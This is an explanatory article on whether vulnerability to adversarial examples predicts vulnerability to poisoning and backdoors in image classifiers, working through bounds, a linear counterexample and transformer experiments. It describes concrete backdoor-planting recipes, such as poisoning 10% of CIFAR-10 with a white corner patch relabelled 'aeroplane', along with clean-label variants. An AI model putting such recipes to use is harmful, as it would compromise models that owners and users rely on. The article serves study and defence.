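# Do adversarial examples and backdoors share a cause? Whether one vulnerability of a neural network predicts the other

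## Adversarial examples, poisoned training data and backdoors

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which a training algorithm sets using examples. Networks that sort images into classes have two well-studied weaknesses. Without changing the network, an attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet the network misclassifies it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For years researchers mostly studied the two attacks separately. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, presented at a computer security conference in 2020, Pang, Shen and colleagues (2019) pointed out that it was unclear what vulnerability to one attack implies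 for the other.

### Classifiers and their gradients

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three if the picture is in colour), and returns a probability for every class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. During training, a loss function scores each answer. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. If the network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat", the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training algorithm then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved a little, and shifts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

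The same calculation also works on the picture. With the parameters held fixed, it measures how the loss would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, which has one number for each brightness value. An attacker can use it to work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

### Adversarial examples

Suppose an attacker has a picture x₀ and wants the network to put it in some other class t. Pang and colleagues write the task as a minimisation:

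x* = the x that minimises ℓ(x, t; θ), subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, which the attacker does not change, and ℓ is the loss with t treated as the correct class, so a low loss means that the network assigns t a high probability. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attack allows. If the attacker wants any wrong class rather than a specific one, the attack instead raises the loss for the correct class.

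Setting a budget for the attacker's change requires a way to measure it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common measures. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If an attacker raises only the first pixel to 0.8, the change is 1 in L0 and 0.6 in both L2 and L∞. If the attacker instead shifts all four pixels by 0.1, the change is 4 in L0, 0.2 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. Which change is smaller therefore depends on the measure, and Carlini and Wagner add that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

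The standard way of finding adversarial examples is projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step looks like this:

new x = Π( x − α · sign(gradient of ℓ(x, t; θ) with respect to x) )

Suppose the attacker has the same four-pixel image, an L∞ budget of 0.1 and a step size α of 0.04, and that the gradient is positive for the first and third pixels and negative for the other two. Brightening the first or third pixel would raise the loss towards t, so the attacker darkens both by 0.04 and brightens the second and fourth by 0.04. The image is now 0.16, 0.54, 0.46, 0.84. The attacker computes the gradient at this new image and steps again. If the signs stay the same, the third step would bring the first pixel to 0.08, which is 0.12 from its original value and over budget. The projection Π moves it back to 0.1, the nearest permitted value.

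In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how well PGD finds the worst permitted change by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence, but not proof, that PGD does about as well as any method that uses only gradients. The quantity of interest is adversarial risk, the share of inputs for which some change within the budget causes an error, and when one attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed. Carlini and Wagner showed this with a defence called defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their new attacks succeeded against it every time.

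The attacks described so far need a different change for each picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a universal perturbation, a single change that works on most pictures. They went through 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Whenever the current pattern failed to fool the network on an image, they added the smallest extra change that would, then trimmed the pattern back to within a size limit. With an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, one nearly invisible pattern changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of validation images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. The changed labels tended to fall into a few dominant classes. Such a pattern resembles a backdoor trigger, except that nobody had tampered with these networks. A pattern that acts as a trigger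 in an untampered model is called a natural trigger.

The main defence is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues stated as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the attack. For each training image, PGD searches for the permitted change δ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images with their correct labels y. Because the model keeps changing, the adversarial examples must be regenerated throughout training. In 2017 this produced a network with 46% accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, and one with over 89% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The training objective covers only the budget and distance measure chosen for δ, so it doesn't guarantee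 robustness to larger changes or changes of another kind.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. Much of the earlier work aimed to make a model worse overall, which the owner would probably notice at the first test. A backdoor, by contrast, leaves ordinary performance largely unchanged. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in a digit classifier that were triggered by a small pattern of bright pixels, or a single bright pixel, in the corner of the image. When the backdoor was designed to make the classifier mistake one chosen digit for another, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of the images that carried the trigger.

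CIFAR-10 is a better example to follow in full because many later experiments use it. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a simple attack. The attacker picks 5, 10 or 20% of the training images at random from outside the target class, paints a white 3×3 square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changes the label to class 0, which in CIFAR-10 is "aeroplane". At 10%, that makes 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. The owner, unaware of the changes, trains a network on the whole set in the usual way. On the 45,000 untouched images, the network can lower its loss by learning what dogs and ships look like. On the other 5,000, using that knowledge raises the loss, because a dog with a white square is labelled "aeroplane", and the square is the one thing those images have in common. The network therefore learns both to recognise the objects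 and to classify images with the square as aeroplanes.

The owner tests the network on clean images. For a backdoor of this type, with 10% of the training images poisoned, *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports a clean accuracy of 91.32%. Normal training of the same architecture gives 93.65%, according to *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard test suite for backdoor attacks and defences. When the attacker adds the square to test images, the network classifies 95.03% of them as aeroplanes.

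At this poisoning rate, a backdoored network's accuracy is therefore slightly below normal. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measured the gap properly by training a second network for each backdoored one, with the same recipe and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, too few to install the backdoor. Across eleven such pairs, the backdoored networks were 2.06 percentage points less accurate. An owner without a second network for comparison would learn little from a score of 91%, and attackers often need far fewer poisoned images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the attack of Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough.

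The 95.03% is an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. Turner and colleagues count only test images from outside the target class, because classifying an aeroplane as an aeroplane doesn't show that the attack worked. Even a clean network scores a little above zero, because it sometimes mistakes a bird for an aeroplane with or without a white square. The clean twins that Xu and colleagues accepted as controls scored between 0.6% and 4.5%.

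The success rate also depends heavily on the attacker's choices. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) varied the strength of the trigger and the share of poisoned data for very small models. On synthetic data with 1% poisoned, success rose from 8% to 30% to 70% as the trigger grew stronger; with 5% poisoned, the same three triggers gave 10%, 67% and 92%. Clean accuracy stayed at 93%. Comparing two networks is therefore of little use unless the trigger and poisoning rate are the same for both.

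### Kinds of trigger and kinds of label

The white square is a patch trigger, which overwrites a few pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Other triggers cover the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a pattern k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into each picture x by the formula αk + (1 − α)x. A small α makes the pattern hard to see in the training data, and the attacker can use a larger α later to activate the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, instead used a slight, smooth warping of the whole image, which people are bad at spotting. A trigger's name does not always match its type. For example, the "blended" trigger in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) is a 3×3 corner patch blended in at a weight of 0.2.

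The distances used for adversarial examples can also measure these triggers. A 3×3 patch on a CIFAR-10 image alters at most 9 of 1,024 pixels, so its L0 distance is tiny, but turning a dark pixel white changes it by nearly the full range in L∞. A whole-image blend with α = 0.2 can change every pixel, but none by more than 0.2. Researchers commonly test CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, and both triggers usually exceed it by a wide margin. A warp can change pixel values a good deal along a sharp edge while the picture looks untouched. An ordinary robustness test would therefore not normally try any of these triggers.

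The attacker also chooses whether to mislabel the poisoned images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, distinguishes dirty-label attacks, which give the poisoned image a label the attacker chooses, from clean-label attacks, in which the label still matches what the image shows. The aeroplane backdoor is dirty-label, so anyone who looked through the data would find dogs labelled "aeroplane".

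Clean-label poisoning avoids mislabelled images, but its simplest version hardly works. Turner and colleagues put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, and even with a quarter of that class poisoned, just one of the ten classes passed 50% attack success. A network that can recognise an aeroplane by its wings doesn't need to learn the square trigger. They then ran PGD on the images first, against a separate network, to make the contents hard to learn from while keeping the labels believable to a person. This left the trigger as the easiest thing to learn, and 75 poisoned images gave more than 50% success for half of the classes. Adversarial perturbations can therefore help plant backdoors, which connects the two attacks but is not yet a reason to think that a network weak against one is weak against the other. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that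 clean-label attacks in general still need more poisoned data and succeed less often than dirty-label ones.

### The two attacks side by side

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by the stage at which they occur. They place backdoors at training and adversarial examples at inference, when the finished model is in use. This is correct but incomplete, because a backdoor attacker must also act at inference to put the trigger into the input.

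| | Adversarial example | Backdoor planted by poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | Before training, then again to show the trigger |
| What changes | The input, within a budget | The training data and so the parameters; later the input |
| What access the attacker needs | The model's parameters, or a substitute model to attack in its place | A way to add or alter some training examples |
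| What researchers measure | Share of inputs on which a change within the budget causes an error | Attack success rate at a stated poisoning rate, together with clean accuracy |

Attackers' access varies widely. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. About 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000 images still gave a success rate of over 90% against a face recognition system. At the other extreme, *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes users who download a trained model from a stranger. The stranger controlled the data, the training schedule and the model, and could have planted a backdoor without poisoning any data.

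The two attacks are closer mathematically than they appear in the table. Pang and colleagues treat a trigger as a universal perturbation, except that the attacker adjusts both the pattern and the model to suit each other. Gu and colleagues had earlier stressed the contrast. They regarded adversarial examples as bugs in honestly trained networks, and they expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs, because detecting a particular feature of an input and treating it specially is part of how a network normally works.

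## What it would mean for one vulnerability to predict the other

Pang and colleagues wanted to know what vulnerability to one attack implies about vulnerability to the other, because a defence should ideally work against both and an attacker might use both at once. They asked what fundamentally connects the two attacks, how the attacks interact when used together, how an attacker could exploit that interaction, and how a defender could respond. An early draft also asked how the complexity of the model and the data affects the interaction. They suggested that a single robustness metric covering both attacks might be a promising starting point for better defences.

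Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, had already written attacks on inputs and attacks on training data as versions of one optimisation problem, but they wanted to know when an attack built against one model also works on another. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, asked more directly whether a network's robustness to one kind of attack affects its robustness to the other.

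The question is hard to answer because people use "vulnerable to poisoning" for two different properties and "predicts" for at least four different relations.

### Easy to poison, or already poisoned

Calling a network vulnerable to poisoning may mean that an attacker could easily plant a backdoor in it, or that it already contains one.

Poisoning susceptibility is how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor. It is a property of the training procedure, which here includes the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, and the clean data. To measure it, a researcher poisons a fixed share of the data, trains a network on the result and counts how often the trigger works. Weng and colleagues did this in 2020 with 5% of the training images poisoned, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training.

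Backdoor risk belongs to a finished model and one particular trigger. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, define it as

backdoor risk = (number of inputs x outside the target class with h(g(x, Δ)) = ŷ) / (number of inputs outside the target class)

Here h is the model, Δ is the trigger, g is the function that adds the trigger to an input, and ŷ is the class the attacker wants. The calculation needs no training.

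In the CIFAR-10 example with the white square, the backdoored network has a backdoor risk of about 95%. If the owner runs the same procedure on clean data, the backdoor risk is a few per cent. The poisoning susceptibility is the same in both cases, because the procedure is the same. So the owner of a clean network can't conclude from its low backdoor risk that it would have been hard to poison.

Adversarial risk, like backdoor risk, is a property of a trained model, so the two can be compared by measuring both on the same model. Comparing adversarial risk with poisoning susceptibility requires at least one training run on poisoned data for each training procedure compared.

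This makes the metric that Pang and colleagues wanted harder to build. *NCCR* (2025) proposes a robustness score based on neuron coverage, roughly a record of which neurons an input activates. According to the paper, inputs with triggers, like adversarial examples, are much less robust than ordinary inputs. Such a score could flag both kinds of attacked input, but it describes a trained model and does not measure susceptibility to poisoning.

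### Four claims

| Claim | What it asserts | What a researcher compares |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Every working trigger is also an adversarial perturbation | Adversarial risk and backdoor risk in one finished model |
| Intervention | Changing a network's robustness to perturbations changes its poisoning susceptibility | The same architecture, trained with and without a defence against perturbations |
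| Association | Models weak against one attack tend to be weak against the other | Both vulnerabilities across many models |
| Interaction | The two attacks help each other when combined | A joint attack and each attack alone |

Containment comes closest to being a mathematical certainty. Let S be the set of changes that the adversarial attack allows. Wei and colleagues assume that adding the trigger to a clean image is always a change in S. They then prove that, for inputs outside the target class,

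backdoor risk ≤ adversarial risk

The proof takes one step. If adding the trigger to an image of a dog makes the network classify it as "aeroplane", then the triggered image is misclassified and lies within S, so the original image already counts towards the adversarial risk.

Wei and colleagues call their assumption quite mild, on the grounds that attackers want triggers people won't notice. That description seems generous. The white square exceeds the usual L∞ budget, and enlarging the budget to fit it doesn't help much, because a budget that allows a black pixel to turn white allows the attacker to change every pixel to any value and so replace the whole picture. Any network that uses more than one class then has an adversarial risk of 100%, and the inequality shows only that backdoor risk is at most 100%.

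The inequality also works in only one direction. Low adversarial risk rules out a widely effective trigger within the budget, but a network with high adversarial risk may have no backdoor. High adversarial risk is common. For example, the ordinarily trained networks of Weng and colleagues classified 0% of the PGD-attacked images correctly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some evidence suggests a closer link than containment requires. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which adversarial perturbations of clean images disproportionately led to the backdoor's target class. The inequality gives no reason to expect this, since it doesn't constrain which wrong class the network outputs.

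The main evidence on intervention is the experiment by Weng and colleagues, in which adversarial training on ImageNet raised the success rate of their backdoor from 3.9% to 65.4%. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found something closer to the opposite on MNIST, where networks that adversarial training had fitted well resisted both the planted backdoor and small perturbations. So the direction of the effect varies between experiments. Containment can't settle the matter, because the ImageNet trigger was a 21×21-pixel sticker, far outside the perturbation budget that the adversarial training covered. A network could become more resistant to perturbations within that budget and also easier to poison with the sticker.

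The evidence that the two vulnerabilities are associated comes from comparing architectures. In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) compared networks from ten neural architecture search methods, in which an algorithm designs the network, with seven architectures designed by people. The algorithm-designed networks tended to be more vulnerable to both adversarial examples and backdoors. They suggest that search methods favour networks that learn quickly, because they judge candidates early in training, and that the properties that make a network learn quickly may make both attacks easier. However, the backdoor attacker in this study starts from a clean model and adjusts the trigger and the parameters together, and so is more powerful than one who can only poison a fixed share of the data.

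Two vulnerabilities can be positively associated across architectures even when an intervention that lowers one raises the other. Suppose that under ordinary training, an invented architecture A has an adversarial risk of 80% and a poisoning susceptibility of 30%, and another, B, has 95% and 60%. Suppose also that adversarial training lowers the adversarial risks to 50% and 65% but raises the susceptibilities to 70% and 90%. The association is positive because B is worse than A on both measures under either kind of training. But an engineer who used adversarial training to make either architecture harder to poison would make it easier to poison.

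Containment doesn't imply association either. A model whose adversarial and backdoor risks are both 60% satisfies the inequality, and so does a model with an adversarial risk of 95% and a backdoor risk of 0%.

A common cause could produce both weaknesses without one leading to the other. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) described such a cause for spaces with concentration of measure, which means that most points lie close to any set holding at least half of the probability. If a classifier on such a space gets even 1% of inputs wrong, most inputs lie a short distance from an error, so an attacker can cause an error by changing them slightly. The argument for poisoning is the same, except that each point is a training set of m examples, and the distance between two training sets is the number of examples that differ. If a bad outcome,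 such as failure on one chosen test image, has some modest chance of happening without an attack, an attacker can make it almost certain by replacing about √m examples with other correctly labelled ones. For 50,000 examples that is about 224, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

This result is elegant, but it is limited in three ways. The poisoning attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. Mahloujifar and colleagues also left open whether natural images form a concentrated space. Finally, the argument covers every classifier that makes a modest share of errors on such a space. If all of them are vulnerable to both attacks, that gives no reason to think the classifiers most vulnerable to one attack are also the most vulnerable to the other.

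Pang and colleagues found that the two attacks interact, since an attacker who adjusts the input and the model together succeeds more often than with either attack alone. That could be true of every network in a set even if the two vulnerabilities were uncorrelated across those networks. A shared cause could also make the same networks weak against both attacks even if combining the attacks gave no advantage.

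### A linear counterexample

Neither vulnerability strictly implies the other. A very small model is enough to show that a network can resist small perturbations and still have a backdoor, and that a network can have adversarial examples without being open to poisoning.

Suppose the model computes the score w·x + v·z and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The weight vector w has length 1, and the absolute value of w·x is always between 1 and 2 on clean data. The extra coordinate z is always 0 on clean data, so its weight v has no effect on any clean score. If v starts at 0, training on clean data leaves it at 0.

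Now an attacker adds negative examples with z = 3, labelled "positive". The most negative of them have w·x = −2, so the model can fit them all once v exceeds 2/3. Suppose training gives v = 1. The full weight vector then has length √2, so an adversarial attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 can move the score by at most 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71. Every clean score is at least 1 in size, so no prediction flips and the adversarial risk is zero. But setting z to 3 adds 3 to the score, which raises the scores of all negative inputs from between −2 and −1 to between 1 and 2, so the backdoor always works. This doesn't contradict containment, because the trigger has length 3, which exceeds the budget of 0.5.

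For the other implication, suppose the designer fixes v at 0 and the attacker has a larger budget of 1.5. The attacker can now move the score by up to 1.5, so every input with a score between −1.5 and 1.5 has an adversarial example. But the attacker can't plant a backdoor in z, however much data they poison, because the model ignores z.

The table gives the figures for scores spread evenly between 1 and 2 in size.

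| Model | v | Adversarial risk, budget 0.5 | Adversarial risk, budget 1.5 | Backdoor risk of z = 3 | Can poisoned data plant a backdoor in z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v free, clean data | 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% | Yes |
| v free, poisoned data | 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| v fixed at 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% | No |

The models in the top and bottom rows compute the same function, so any test that only checks the finished models' outputs, including every possible adversarial attack, must give identical results for both. Yet one training procedure is highly vulnerable to poisoning through z and the other is immune to it. A robustness score can therefore be at best a statistical guide to poisoning susceptibility, and only across training procedures where the two happen to be correlated.

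### A theorem in the other direction

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem that seems to conflict with this: under certain conditions, a network that has adversarial examples also has a backdoor. They studied federated learning, in which many users train a shared model on their private data and a malicious user can submit altered parameters. They define a backdoor as another setting of the parameters that gives the attacker's chosen labels to a few unusual inputs and still labels the rest correctly. The inputs need not contain a trigger. In one experiment, the backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier labels pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks.

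The proof changes the weights of a single layer. The numbers that reach this layer form a table with one row per input, ordinary or attacked. If the rows are linearly independent, the attacker can choose new weights that give each row any output. The attacker keeps the old outputs for the ordinary inputs and gives each attacked input the output that the layer used to give for its adversarial version. The size of the weight change is at most ε√k/ρ, where ε is the perturbation budget, k is the number of attacked inputs, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the table, which is near zero when the rows are almost dependent.

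Linear independence guarantees that the backdoor exists whether or not the network has any adversarial examples within a small budget, because the attacker could instead copy the output for an ordinary picture of a truck. The adversarial examples only help to keep the weight change small. Linear independence is also a strict condition, since the layer must receive at least as many numbers per input as there are inputs. The linear model fails it once the inputs outnumber the coordinates, and fixing v rules out the edit to z anyway. So the theorem doesn't show that adversarial examples make a training procedure easy to poison.

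### Manoj and Blum on unused capacity

In the linear example, the attacker succeeds because the model has a weight that has no effect on clean data. Manoj and Blum generalized this observation into a theory of two-class problems. The learner picks a classifier from a set H to minimize errors on the training data. The attacker has a set of permitted patches, which change a clean input without changing its true label, and adds patched examples with the wrong label to the training data.

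Their main definition is the memorization capacity. It is the largest number k for which there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, Xₖ such that, for every way of giving each set a label bᵢ of +1 or −1, some classifier ĥ in H satisfies both

ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ

Pr[ĥ(x) = h\*(x)] = 1 for x drawn from the clean data

where h\* is the true classifier. In other words, the learner can label these k sets in any way whatever and still make no mistakes on clean data. In the linear example, the negative inputs with z = 3 form one such set: v = 1 labels them positive, v = 0 labels them negative, and neither choice affects a clean input.

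To apply this to backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only sets that the attacker can produce by patching inputs outside the target class. Their main result is that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least 1, but not if it is 0. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share can be tiny. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the definition and the result.

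Unused input directions are one source of capacity. If a linear classifier has d coordinates, the clean data occupy only s dimensions, and the attacker may add any fixed pattern, the capacity is at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, a random pattern will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker needn't know what the clean data look like. By contrast, the capacity is zero for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin if the clean data fill a convex region around the origin, right up to the boundary. Other classifiers can have capacity even when clean data fill the input space. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label changes sign s times along the interval, and the learner allows d changes. Even if clean data cover the whole interval, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because a spare pair of sign changes can relabel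 a set so small that clean data have zero probability of landing in it.

A learner that limits the length of its weight vector can sometimes detect the attack. Manoj and Blum consider linear classifiers with a margin γ, the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean input, and triggers no longer than γ. Their learner keeps the weight vector no longer than 1/γ and must give every training example a score with an absolute value of at least 1. With enough poisoned examples it can't fit the data, and that failure signals the attack. The same kind of limit would work in the linear example, provided w separates the clean data as widely as possible, because the clean data already require a weight vector of length 1, which leaves no length for v.

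The theory gives an exact condition only for whether a backdoor is possible. Large neural networks can often fit even random labels, so most presumably have spare capacity, and a yes-or-no condition can't rank them. The condition also has no term for the trained model's adversarial risk, and Manoj and Blum left open whether memorization capacity helps explain adversarial examples. The linear example does show a modest connection. When the backdoor takes up the spare weight, the distance from the nearest clean input to the boundary falls from 1 to 0.71. At a budget of 0.8, the clean model has no adversarial examples, while the poisoned one has them for about 13% of inputs.

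## Whether a planted backdoor shows up in a model's adversarial examples

If every working trigger is also an adversarial perturbation, planting a backdoor should change a model's adversarial examples. However, the share of images on which an attack succeeds barely changes, because ordinary networks already fail on nearly all of them. The wrong classes that the attack produces change a good deal for some backdoors and hardly at all for others.

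### Triggers larger than the budget

Wei and colleagues proved that backdoor risk is no greater than adversarial risk, but only for triggers within the perturbation budget. Common triggers are at least five times as large as the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.03).

| Trigger | Largest change to any value | Multiple of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, full contrast | 1.0 | 32 |
| Blend with α = 0.2 | up to 0.2 | 6.4 |
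| WaNet warp, CIFAR-10 | 0.172 on average | 5.5 |
| WaNet warp, Tiny ImageNet | 0.348 on average | 11 |

Wei and colleagues measured the two averages for WaNet, and the other figures follow from how the triggers work. The patch is still too large if changes are measured by their L2 norm. It changes 27 numbers (nine pixels in three colours) by up to 1 each, so its L2 norm can reach √27, or about 5.2, while the largest change that the 8/255 budget allows on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 1.7.

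Wei and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.2 in their experiments. That is just enough for the blend and the average CIFAR-10 warp, but not for a high-contrast patch. It also lets an attacker shift every pixel by a fifth of the full range, which is easy to see.

Even for triggers within the budget, the bound is of little use for ordinary networks because their adversarial risk is so high. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that PGD reduced accuracy to 0.01% in an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and to 0.24% in one containing a blended backdoor. Adversarial risk is therefore at least 99.99% for the clean network and 99.76% for the infected one, so the infected network looks marginally safer by this measure. The bound permits a backdoor risk of almost 100% in both, although the trigger worked on every image in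 the infected network and would presumably do very little in the clean one.

Wei and colleagues also derive narrower versions of the bound. If the trigger adds the same pattern to every image, backdoor risk can't exceed the universal adversarial risk, which is the largest share of images that any single permitted perturbation can fool. If the defender knows the target class, only perturbations that lead to that class need to count. A low value on either measure would mean the backdoor risk is low, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found on ImageNet that clean networks can also have high universal risk.

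### Adversarial examples that two models share

Wei and colleagues obtained a more useful bound by comparing an infected model with a copy that a defender is trying to repair. They sort the copy's adversarial examples by how the infected model classifies them.

| Type | Repaired model's answer | Infected model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| I (shared) | A wrong class | The same wrong class |
| II | A wrong class | The true class |
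| III | A wrong class | A different wrong class |

Take an image on which the trigger worked in the infected model. If the trigger still works after the repair, both models put the triggered image in the target class, so it is a shared adversarial example. Adversarial examples of types II and III can't be triggered images that still work, and the defender can ignore them. For images on which the trigger never worked, the defender still has to count adversarial examples of every type, in case the repair makes the trigger start working. Wei and colleagues call the resulting quantity the sub-adversarial risk, and they prove that

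backdoor risk ≤ sub-adversarial risk ≤ adversarial risk

Suppose 100 test images lie outside the target class, and the trigger worked on 95 of them in the infected model. After a repair, PGD can still fool the repaired model on 90 of those 95 and on four of the other five. But it can find a change that leads both models to the same wrong class for only 30 of the 95. The ordinary bound is then 94% and the tighter one is 34%.

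In practice, the defender doesn't know which images the trigger worked on, so Wei and colleagues assume it worked on all of them. For images outside the target class, this assumption lowers the bound by at most one minus the infected model's backdoor risk, which is 5 percentage points for a backdoor that works 95% of the time.

A defender can use the tighter bound to guide a repair, but not to determine whether a model needs one. Before the repair starts, the two models are identical, so they have the same adversarial examples and the two bounds are equal.

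### Where an infected model's errors go

Niu and colleagues examined which wrong classes networks assign to adversarial examples. They ran untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In a clean network, the adversarial examples spread almost evenly over the ten classes. In a network with a backdoor leading to class 0, more than 40% ended up in class 0. When they made each of the ten classes the backdoor's target in turn, the most common wrong class always matched the target. They found the same pattern with several kinds of trigger, on German traffic signs and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and with both PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack.

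Niu and colleagues also compared the images' features, the numbers that the last convolutional layer passes to the final classification step. For a warping backdoor on CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the triggered images was 0.90 to the infected network's adversarial examples and 2.64 to a clean network's. With four other backdoors, the first distance ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 and the second from 1.60 to 2.09. On traffic signs the gap was sometimes much smaller. For a patch backdoor, for example, the distances were 0.87 and 1.18. They suspect that planting a backdoor creates neurons that respond to the trigger, and that adversarial attacks tend to activate the same neurons.

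These distances are weaker evidence than they appear. Last-layer features largely determine the predicted class, so images that a network puts in the same class tend to have similar features. If the network classifies 40% of the adversarial examples and nearly all the triggered images as the target class, many of the distances will be short whether or not the attack used the backdoor. Distances measured in earlier layers would be a better test.

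Niu and colleagues also proved a theorem for a linear classifier (logistic regression with K classes). The clean images occupy only some of the input dimensions, and the attacker adds a fixed pattern P to ℓ training images. Let r be the adversarial perturbation and r_P the part of it that lies along P. Under certain conditions on the margin and the budget,

|r_P| / |r| ≥ (√2 − 1)a / √[ (√2 − 1)²a² + (a + c)² ]

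where a = ℓ|P|², c = √2·K/(e^τ + K), and τ is the margin by which the clean images can be separated.

Since c is always below √2, it has little effect once the attacker has poisoned many images, and the right-hand side approaches its maximum of 0.38. An overlap of 0.38 corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees, so the theorem guarantees much less than Niu and colleagues conclude, which is that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger. The overlap is still far above chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by about 0.02.

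The linear example with weights w and v behaves the same way. The most damaging L2 perturbation points along the weight vector. In the clean model v is 0, so the perturbation has no overlap with the trigger coordinate z. After poisoning, w and v both have length 1, and the overlap rises to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

### Tests inside vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* examines the earlier layers of a different kind of network. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares, represents each as a list of numbers called a token, and updates the tokens layer by layer. An additional token gathers information from the whole image, and the network uses that token to produce its answer. The researchers studied backdoored transformers from the BackdoorBench collection, whose makers had poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images.

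Because they knew each trigger, they could run the same images through a network with and without it. At each layer they then calculated

r = average of (activations with the trigger − activations without it)

They call r the backdoor direction. Adding it to the activations of clean images at one well-chosen layer sent 93.7% of them to the target class on average. To check that the backdoor depends on this direction, they replaced each weight matrix W that writes to the tokens with

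W − r̂r̂ᵀW

where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. The subtraction removes the part of the output that lies along r̂. Across 33 networks, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, which still worked on 53.9% of images in one of the networks.

After finding the direction, the researchers tested whether adversarial attacks use it. They ran PGD on clean images with the usual budget of 8/255. The table gives the share of the resulting images that the networks assigned to the target class, calculated from the researchers' counts for networks trained with 10% poisoned data.

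| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 19.6% | 7.6% | – |
| Optimised patch (TrojanNN) | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Blend | 19.5% | 0.2% | – |
| Warp (WaNet) | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Faint pattern, different for each image (SSBA) | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| Reduced colour depth (BPP) | 20.5% | 41.5% | – |
| *Even spread over all classes* | *10%* | *1%* | *0.5%* |

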